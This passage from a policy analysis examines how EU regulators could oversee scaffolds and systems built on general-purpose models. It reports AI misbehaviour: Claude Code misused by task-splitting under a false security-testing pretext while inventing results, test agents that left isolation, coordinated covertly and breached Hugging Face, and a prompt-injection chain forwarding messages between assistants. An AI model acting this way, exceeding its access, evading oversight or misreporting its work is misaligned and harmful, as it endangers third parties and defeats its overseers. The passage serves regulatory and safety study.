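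If a reseller also offers the model, Brandt may miss a trigger even when its own data are accurate. Suppose half of all harmful attempts come through a cloud company that runs B1 on its own servers. Agents account for 4 percent of the attempts Brandt can observe and 10 percent of those at the reseller. The overall share is 7 percent, well past the trigger, but Brandt sees only 4 percent. Its contract should therefore require the reseller to run the same sampling and report the totals, and should name a contact for urgent cases.

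Most of the signals in Brandt's table don't exist for downloaded parameters. Brandt could run the model in each popular new scaffold itself, but it would learn only what people could do with the model, not how many were doing it.

### What usage studies show

Anthropic's study of how people integrate models in practice covered 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from the public API and about 500,000 Claude Code sessions, from late 2025 to early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API tool calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. About 80 percent of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent of actions seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

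Harder tasks had less human supervision. People were involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones, such as finding unknown software flaws.

Human approval also changed with experience. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent, so many of them were probably still watching. But if Brandt estimated human approval from its first month of customers, it would probably overstate how many would still approve each command a year later.

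Claude classified the tool calls, and in checks it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 73 percent is best read as an upper bound. The study also covered only one provider, Anthropic, and sampling by tool call gives extra weight to long jobs.

For systemic risk, the study's most serious limit is a privacy rule that removes any type of activity with too few customers, so a criminal group with three accounts would not appear in the results. The study is therefore good evidence about the systems most people build, but very weak evidence about what attackers build.

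Anthropic also cites two 2025 studies with similarly reassuring findings. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that agents in real use tended to be simple and supervised by people. Yang and colleagues found that people used Perplexity, an AI search engine, mostly for productivity and learning tasks.

That picture may already be out of date. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people up to April 2026. It reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

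### Privacy and commercial secrecy

Brandt could learn more by reading more sessions, but customers have reasons besides patient privacy to object. A start-up with its own coding agent won't want to show its scaffold to Brandt, which sells a competing one. The Code preserves confidentiality obligations under EU law, and its example methods include logging that protects privacy.

A sensible compromise is to collect two kinds of information under different rules. Brandt can count tools, tokens and approvals across all customers without reading any content, and an outside firm could collect descriptions of customers' architectures and give Brandt only the totals. A small team that doesn't work on products could read the sessions of accounts that the filters have flagged, and Brandt would log everything the team opened.

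Neither method would find a careful attacker who triggers no flags and whose activity looks ordinary in the totals. Collecting more data might help, but at some point the loss of privacy would outweigh the gain, and customers would leave for a provider that watched them less. Brandt should allow for such attackers in its safety margin.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude Code

Past incidents can show whether a routine like Brandt's would have helped, but the path to an incident looks clearer afterwards. A fair review therefore counts only evidence that existed before the incident, and establishes who had it and how often similar evidence had appeared without an incident following.

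In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and a handful of confirmed break-ins. The report estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

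The attackers built a hostile integration on a legitimate product. Their framework connected Claude Code to ordinary security tools through an open standard and split the operation into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. They also told Claude they worked for security firms and were doing defensive tests.

Anthropic could have foreseen this kind of integration. In June 2025 it had identified an earlier case in which an attacker used Claude in break-ins, with a person directing the work much more closely. Anthropic also wrote, when it announced the case, that its own tests had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. But neither piece of evidence showed which group would build such an integration or when. Anthropic says it had expected the capabilities to grow, but the speed of the change stood out.

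An earlier test with a task-splitting scaffold would probably have shown that safeguards that check one request at a time were too weak, and might have led Anthropic to improve its detection of whole operations sooner. But a capability test could have misled testers, because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. They might have been reassured by a low success rate, which matters less to an attacker who can pursue 30 targets at once.

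Monitoring eventually stopped the campaign. The sustained activity triggered detection, and Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it couldn't have known whether the group was also using other companies' models. The case still matters to those companies because an incident with a similar model is one of the grounds for updating a Model Report.

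### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. An internal model that OpenAI never intended to release accounted for most of the activity, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The dangerous integration was OpenAI's own test environment. Thousands of agents shared a service for installing software packages, worked without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, and in some cases had far larger reasoning budgets than customers get.

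Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to work alone, communicated through an improvised message board on the shared service, and about 700 joined the attack.

Since there was no release, it is fairer to ask what OpenAI knew before it resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI gives the following dates in its technical report.

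| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders handling the July outage did not grasp the significance of this activity |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a test that was using the service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
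| 5 July | Responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the service | OpenAI took it offline, closed known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face found the breach before OpenAI, whose agents had caused it, and publicly disclosed it on 16 July, three days before that last alert. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked for the agents' stolen credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

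The risk was easier to see without hindsight here than in the espionage case, because OpenAI's own staff had seen the relevant behaviour weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. We can't judge how serious the failure was without also knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Still, the 27 June alert would have met any reasonable threshold for reopening an assessment, since agents meant to be isolated were communicating and reaching other parts of the network.

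More testing of single agents would probably have changed little, but two other checks might have helped. First, OpenAI could have looked for impossible tasks in advance and given agents a way to report them. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Second, it could have tested many agents together on the shared service, with the largest reasoning budgets. Agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board, so extra inference compute affected the models' behavior as well as their capabilities.

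*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's product safeguards could have made a large difference. In a test created after the incident, a production scaffold and system prompt reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and its two accounts name different products, ChatGPT and Codex. If the result holds, a safety test of the finished product would have revealed very little of the danger in the laboratory.

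OpenAI also says its current monitor of the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had not studied when they built it.

Outsiders can check only part of this account. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the independent investigators to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment beyond free use of its models, and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of the warnings in May comes from OpenAI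 itself.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule much like the ones in Brandt's table. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas on 27 June staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it.

### A popular framework from someone else

The most common surprise for a provider may be neither an attack nor a failed test. Suppose an independent developer publishes a free agent framework, called Courier here, two months after B1's release. Courier gives a model access to its user's email, files and accounts, and keeps it running all day. Any model will work, and many of Brandt's customers choose B1. (Courier is invented too.)

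Before release, Brandt could have predicted each of Courier's features, since it had already tested B1 with tools, long sessions and emails from strangers. But it couldn't have known that one free program would combine them and spread so fast.

How often Brandt has to check depends on how fast use grows. Suppose 40 of its 30,000 customers use Courier in the first week and the number doubles every week. Courier would pass Brandt's 1 percent threshold of 300 customers after about three weeks and reach 5 percent just over two weeks later. It would reach every customer in less than ten weeks, so a quarterly review could miss the whole rise. A weekly count would give Brandt about two weeks to test Courier before it reaches 5 percent.

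Earlier testing wouldn't necessarily have changed Brandt's decision to release B1. Brandt could use its tests with hostile emails to estimate roughly how often B1 follows a stranger's instructions. But those tests wouldn't cover the risk that, once thousands of people install the same program with the same weak default settings, one malicious message could work against all of them.

If Brandt had kept the test environment ready, it could run those emails through Courier in a day or two and warn the developer about the settings. It could also require approval for outgoing messages in sessions that match Courier's tool descriptions. That would protect ordinary users, but someone who wanted to avoid the check could rename the tools.

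## How regulators can check the work and fill the gaps

So far only Brandt has checked Brandt's work. It chose which integrations to list and test, and it has a commercial interest in selling B1. An outside reviewer can start with the description of integrations that Brandt must keep under Measure 10.1(2) of the Code and give to the AI Office on request. The description has to cover only the integrations Brandt knows about, so a short one can mean either that B1 has few integrations or that Brandt never looked for others.

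### A review of B1

Suppose a reviewer from the AI Office examines B1 some months after its release. (Brandt and the reviewer's findings are both invented.) She first asks how Brandt learned about the integrations in its description. She requests the records of its search, the sources it decided not to use, and the monitoring terms in its reseller contract. If Brandt has never asked its 20 largest customers what they built, its search may be inadequate even if its description is accurate.

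She then compares the description with Brandt's tests, feature by feature.

| Feature | Integration description | Tests Brandt relies on | Reviewer's next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended running time | Up to 24 hours | 8 hours | Ask for a longer test |
| Requests at once | Up to 50 | 20 copies | Ask why 20 is enough |
| Files from outside | Some customers' scaffolds bypass the input filter | The filter read every file | Rerun the safeguard test without the filter |
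| Tokens per task | Up to 20 million | 20 million, with an allowance for 200 million | None |

Gaps like these can arise without any dishonesty, because the product team may write the description and the safety team the test report.

Next she looks for public integrations that Brandt left out. She makes her own list from code repositories, product directories and complaints, without using Brandt's list of 40. Of the 25 integrations she finds, 20 (80 percent) are also on Brandt's list. If Brandt found the same share of all public integrations, there are about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50, and Brandt missed about ten, including the five she found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate is probably too low, because popular products are likely to appear on both lists, and it doesn't cover private systems.

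Leaving out an integration isn't necessarily a breach. If the five missing products only repackage what Brandt has tested, the regulator can ask Brandt to add them to the list. If one of them gives B1 a new combination of tools and running time, the regulator should test it.

She can rerun only a few configurations. Brandt's four key features for cyber risk give 16 combinations. If Brandt's results are too low for two of these, a random choice of four has only a 45 percent chance of including at least one of them. She therefore chooses three deliberately: the configuration with the highest reported risk, one that Brandt left out, and plain chat, to check that her equipment reproduces Brandt's results. She picks a fourth at random so that Brandt can't predict it.

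For the coding agent, she uses 50 new tasks of similar difficulty, in case Brandt tuned its agent to the old ones. Brandt reported that B1 solved 45 of 100 tasks. With samples of this size, chance could explain a difference of up to about 17 percentage points, so a score of 54 percent would be weak evidence of a mistake. A score of 66 percent would be hard to explain by chance, although she should check that her tasks weren't easier. A low score could just mean that she set up the agent less well than Brandt did.

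Brandt added 15 points to its measured score to allow for under-elicitation. If the 66 percent holds up, the same allowance gives 81 percent. In Brandt's pessimistic case, that would raise the expected number of successful misuses from 17.3 to 21.7 a year, above Brandt's limit of 20. Brandt would then have to reopen the assessment even though B1 itself hadn't changed.

### What the AI Office can demand

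The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to hand over documents and any other information needed to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the information is insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

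The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Brandt had a turnover of €2 billion, its maximum would be €60 million. According to Mondaq, a provider can also be fined for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 101* page says the provider has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

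For her reruns, the reviewer needs access to both the product as customers get it and a version with few safeguards. Ordinary API access would let her test Brandt's filters, account monitoring and usage limits, but refusals would hide some of B1's capability. She could measure that capability with the parameters alone, but she couldn't test the safeguards, because they run on Brandt's servers.

An implementing regulation in force since 10 August covers the technical means of access that providers must give and the selection of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS wrote that, under the draft, the Commission might require access through APIs, source code, model weights (the parameters) and hosting infrastructure. Access to the hosting infrastructure would matter most for checking how a model is built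 into a system, because providers run many of their safeguards there.

The AI Office can also learn about a missing integration from other people. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels:

- Staff and contractors with inside knowledge of a model provider can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool.
- Companies that build on a model can complain under Article 89(2) if they suspect its provider of breaking Articles 53 to 55.
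- Anyone can use the general complaints tool for AI systems in the AI Office's remit, but not for breaches of the model rules.

A Brandt customer who finds that the documentation omits a dangerous setting could therefore complain, as could a Brandt engineer. An independent security researcher who found the same problem would have no equivalent formal channel unless she also built on B1. She could still publish her findings, and the AI Office could follow them up.

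### The first four months of enforcement

On 31 July, two days before the powers took effect, the Commission presented a new enforcement team. The Associated Press story *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, published by KIRO 7, reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026).

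The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq describes two sets. One covered model safety and security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and the Commission didn't name its recipients. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. External evaluations and monitoring are relevant to integration, but it isn't publicly known whether the AI Office asked companies which scaffolds they had tested.

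The Commission linked its questions to incidents in which models broke out of test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German news site Heise. It was also building its own secure environments to test advanced models without relying on companies' claims. These environments will be more useful for checking integration if they include common scaffolds, realistic tools and large token budgets. Otherwise the Commission could repeat the mistake of testing only the bare model.

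In October, the Commission was still reviewing the answers. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, had replied about safety and security, but Mondaq's more detailed account gives the figure of 30 for the requests about training data. Arab48 adds that the requests don't prove a violation, and that models released before the obligations began have a transitional period. A reviewer should therefore check a model's release date before deciding which duties apply.

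Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. She also mentioned guidance for companies on evaluating their models and how long the evaluations should take. Such guidance could settle much of what the Code leaves open about agents, such as how long an agent should run in a test or how many copies should work together.

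News coverage up to early December describes requests and reviews, but no fine or restriction on a model. After only four months, this isn't necessarily a sign of weak enforcement. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He also thought an order to stop using a system until its owner proves compliance could hurt a company more than a fine.

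Staffing may limit the AI Office more than its legal powers do. It also has to deal with copyright, training data and a growing number of AI systems. In July 2026, EU legislators required that the office have adequate resources, but they made this subject to the ordinary budget procedure, so no particular sum is guaranteed.

### Who supervises systems after the Omnibus

That requirement is part of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act. It was in force by 29 July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose developer also developed the underlying model. This now includes systems built on a model from another company in the same group. The AI Office also supervises AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, whoever developed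 those systems.

There are exceptions for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities supervise those systems and most systems that companies build on someone else's model.

| System built on B1 | Supervisor |
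|---|---|
| Brandt's coding agent | AI Office |
| A coding agent from Brandt's sister company | AI Office |
| The retailer's refund assistant | National authority |
| An assistant inside a very large social network | AI Office |
| Brandt's own safety system for a power grid | National authority |

The change helps a reviewer of B1 because the AI Office now supervises both the model and the coding agent. Under Article 75a, the AI Office can enter Brandt's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and order Brandt to explain the agent or keep data about it. It can use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which would presumably include checking B1 under Article 55. If Brandt refused to cooperate, the AI Office could impose a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, or about €274,000 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion.

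Supervision of the retailer's assistant is still split between the national authority, which examines the refund product, and the AI Office, which examines B1. If the assistant leaks customer data because the scaffold passes emails to B1 without filtering them, each regulator could reasonably see the problem as the other's responsibility.

The Omnibus also added few safety duties for general agents. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, a general coding agent may not fall under those rules. The AI Office could therefore find a serious weakness in an agent and have to deal with it mainly through the company that supplied the model, even though someone else built the agent.

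### The boundary between a model and a system

The division of duties also assumes that people can distinguish the model from the system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents and found no clear, consistent boundary between the two. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

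That definition is clear but differs from the Code's. A built-in tool for running code is part of a model version under the Code, but part of the system under Sun and colleagues' definition. If Brandt moved the tool from its API into a separate product, it might argue that the tool was no longer part of the model. A reviewer could answer that recital (b) depends on whether Brandt foresees the model and tool being combined, which it still does, so it should make little difference whether the tool is classed as part of the model or the system.

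The boundary between model and system has already affected who takes the blame. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system because its components had led the model to produce that material. A similar approach could work for a scaffold that turns an ordinary model into an attack tool, but only after someone has been harmed and the authorities have found the developer.

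A less advanced model may fall outside the systemic-risk rules. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) concludes that, as the Act now reads, a risk counts as systemic only if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. The paper criticises this because older and smaller models can also do widespread harm. One of its examples is "nudification", in which people use image models far from the frontier to make fake nude pictures of real people.

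EU legislators dealt with that harm by banning systems. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not market an AI system intended to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system that lacks adequate safeguards if producing such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Companies must account for foreseeable ways around their safeguards that need no significant technical modification. Breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

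The ban shows that lawmakers can apply a foreseeability test to whoever builds a system, even if they didn't develop the model. The same rule would be harder to write for cyberattacks, because security companies need systems that attack networks, whereas nobody has a legitimate need for a system that makes child sexual abuse material.

### A model inside a large platform

When someone builds a model into a social network, the EU's Digital Services Act also applies. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services. These include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, threats to elections and public security, and harm to public health or minors.

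Grok, xAI's model, shows how the two laws overlap. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act after manipulated sexual images made with Grok appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Grok can generate such images, and X can spread them to millions of people. A regulator who tested only Grok would miss the spread, and one who checked only X's ordinary moderation might miss how easily Grok makes new images.

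Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model built into a very large platform can be presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties if the platform follows the Digital Services Act, unless significant risks outside that law emerge. The Omnibus likewise makes the platform's risk assessment, mitigation and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing the AI system, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches afterwards.

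Starting with the platform is sensible for manipulated images, since its operator knows how content spreads, but the platform's assessment would be a poor substitute in Brandt's cyber scenario. If a social network with 60 million EU users connected B1 to private messages, its assessment might cover fraudulent messages but would hardly establish whether B1 can break into a payroll company. Brandt should therefore not rely on the presumption for that risk.

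Some risks arise only when an AI model is combined with a platform. For example, one user's assistant could follow instructions in a malicious message to forward it to all her contacts, whose assistants would do the same. Hacker and colleagues argue that companies should assess how AI changes the platform's risks, how the platform changes the AI's risks, and what new risks the two create together. The network and Brandt would have to share information to do this, since the network can measure how far a message spreads and Brandt can measure how often B1 follows the instructions in it.

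The Omnibus makes this harder because regulators can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the Commission's platform team learned about the spreading messages, the AI Office could not use the team's file without the network's consent. It could request the information again under its own powers, which would protect the company's rights but give the messages more time to spread.

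### What integration audits have covered

A regulator that wants to hire outside auditors for this work has few established methods to draw on. Davis and colleagues searched six databases in November 2024 and added papers from their own collection, for a total of 4,259 documents. After removing duplicates and retracted papers and screening the rest, they kept 58 documents about audits that looked beyond the model.

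The reviewers found audits at three kinds of connection: between components of one system, between a system and the people or organisation using it, and between two or more AI systems. The last kind most resembles the relationship between Brandt and its customers, and the reviewers had the most trouble finding ways to reduce faults there. Model providers and integrators rarely worked together to trace a problem from one to the other.

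Only 17 of the 58 documents covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI, while 20 covered healthcare. The documents listed 33 qualities that an audit might assess, but few of these were specific to integration. Forty documents covered technical performance, while six covered compatibility (whether the connected parts work together), five covered completeness, and four covered oversight (who has the authority to make and overrule decisions). Some audits that were presented as assessing a whole system measured only the model's accuracy.

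Davis and colleagues note that independent auditors in aviation follow a recognised standard. But nearly three quarters of the AI audits used an internal approach, and fewer than 5 percent of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues conclude that the AI audits are closer to evaluations than to formal audits.

The search is two years old and covered only documents in English, mostly from academic databases, so it may have missed private audits and recent work on agents. Still, its findings give the AI Office a reason to specify in detail the work it wants. A contract to "audit B1's integrations" could lead to almost any kind of study, whereas one to rerun four named configurations and trace every failed safeguard through the scaffold would produce results that others could compare.

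### Options for wider oversight

The gap between model rules and system rules also exists in the United States. Goemans and colleagues say that California's SB 53 and New York's 2025 legislation, like the AI Act, focus on developers' decisions about building and releasing models. They would keep such rules but add oversight of systems, companies, agents and cloud services.

| Option | What it would catch | Main cost | Main objection |
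|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter duties on model providers | Common scaffolds and large token budgets that providers test too lightly | More testing by a few well-funded companies | They still can't anticipate every scaffold |
| Duties on builders of unusually capable systems | Products that make a model much more capable than its provider's tests showed | Testing expertise that small builders may lack | The relevant builders are hard to find among so many |
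| Oversight of companies | Poor internal decisions and risky internal use | Audits, reporting and perhaps registration | It can become box-ticking and favour established companies |
| Oversight of agents | Agents that collude, conflict or pass on errors | Shared identifiers, protocols and multi-agent tests | Malicious users can avoid the identifiers |
| Oversight of cloud services | Heavy misuse of downloadable models on rented computers | Monitoring equipment and some loss of privacy | It may be legally and commercially unworkable |

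The AI Office could begin with stricter model-level duties, because it already has the necessary powers. For example, it could publish a short list of reference scaffolds and token budgets that every provider of a model with systemic risk should test, and update the list twice a year. No company could then claim not to know about a popular scaffold on the list. Providers might tune their models to the listed scaffolds and neglect others, so the AI Office should also test models with scaffolds it hasn't announced.

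Duties on system builders would fill the largest legal gap. They would need a high threshold, because most products add little to a model's capability. For example, the duty could apply when a product scored at least 15 percentage points higher than the provider's best reported configuration. An agent that raised B1's score from 45 to 70 percent would qualify, and the refund assistant would not. Running Brandt's 100 tasks once would cost €1,000 at €10 per attempt, so computing power would not be the main burden.

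A small builder doesn't have Brandt's tasks or results, and Brandt has good reason to keep the tasks secret, so Brandt or the AI Office could run the test for the builder. Regulators could also decide who must take the test based on features such as network access and the ability to run unattended. Otherwise, a company that never measures its product would never reach the threshold. But if an anonymous developer publishes a scaffold for free, regulators may have no staff to fine or product to withdraw.

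Company-level oversight covers risks that product rules would miss. In July's breach of Hugging Face, the dangerous integration was OpenAI's internal test environment, and staff had seen warning signs beforehand. A better model test or a product rule would not necessarily have made them stop. An outside auditor authorised to examine alerts and ask why work continued might have stopped them. The Code already requires signatories to assign responsibility for risk, so regulators could check how they have done this before creating a licence that small competitors might struggle to get.

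The same incident is a reason to test many agents together, because the agents coordinated the attack. Goemans and colleagues also suggest unique identifiers for agents, limits on what they can access, and protocols for how they communicate. Criminals could remove the identifiers, but banks and software companies could then refuse unidentified agents. These companies would need a process for exceptions to avoid shutting out small developers whose harmless agents don't use the identifiers.

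Cloud oversight is the least ready option, though it is one of the few that could reach people who misuse a downloadable model. Goemans and colleagues say that nobody has investigated its feasibility in depth, and large-scale searches for rare misuse would affect many innocent customers. Before anyone requires cloud companies to inspect customers' work, regulators could run a voluntary trial in which the companies measure how often their alarms are wrong.

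Critics of this broader approach worry that adding many kinds of oversight too early would spread resources thinly and create overlapping rules. This is a serious concern because the AI Office has a small staff. Goemans and colleagues reply that waiting for model-level rules to fail would leave regulators unprepared. A regulator could address both concerns by enforcing the existing model duties now and trying the system threshold on a few well-known agents. It would then make the threshold law only if it found dangerous gains that the model providers' tests had missed.
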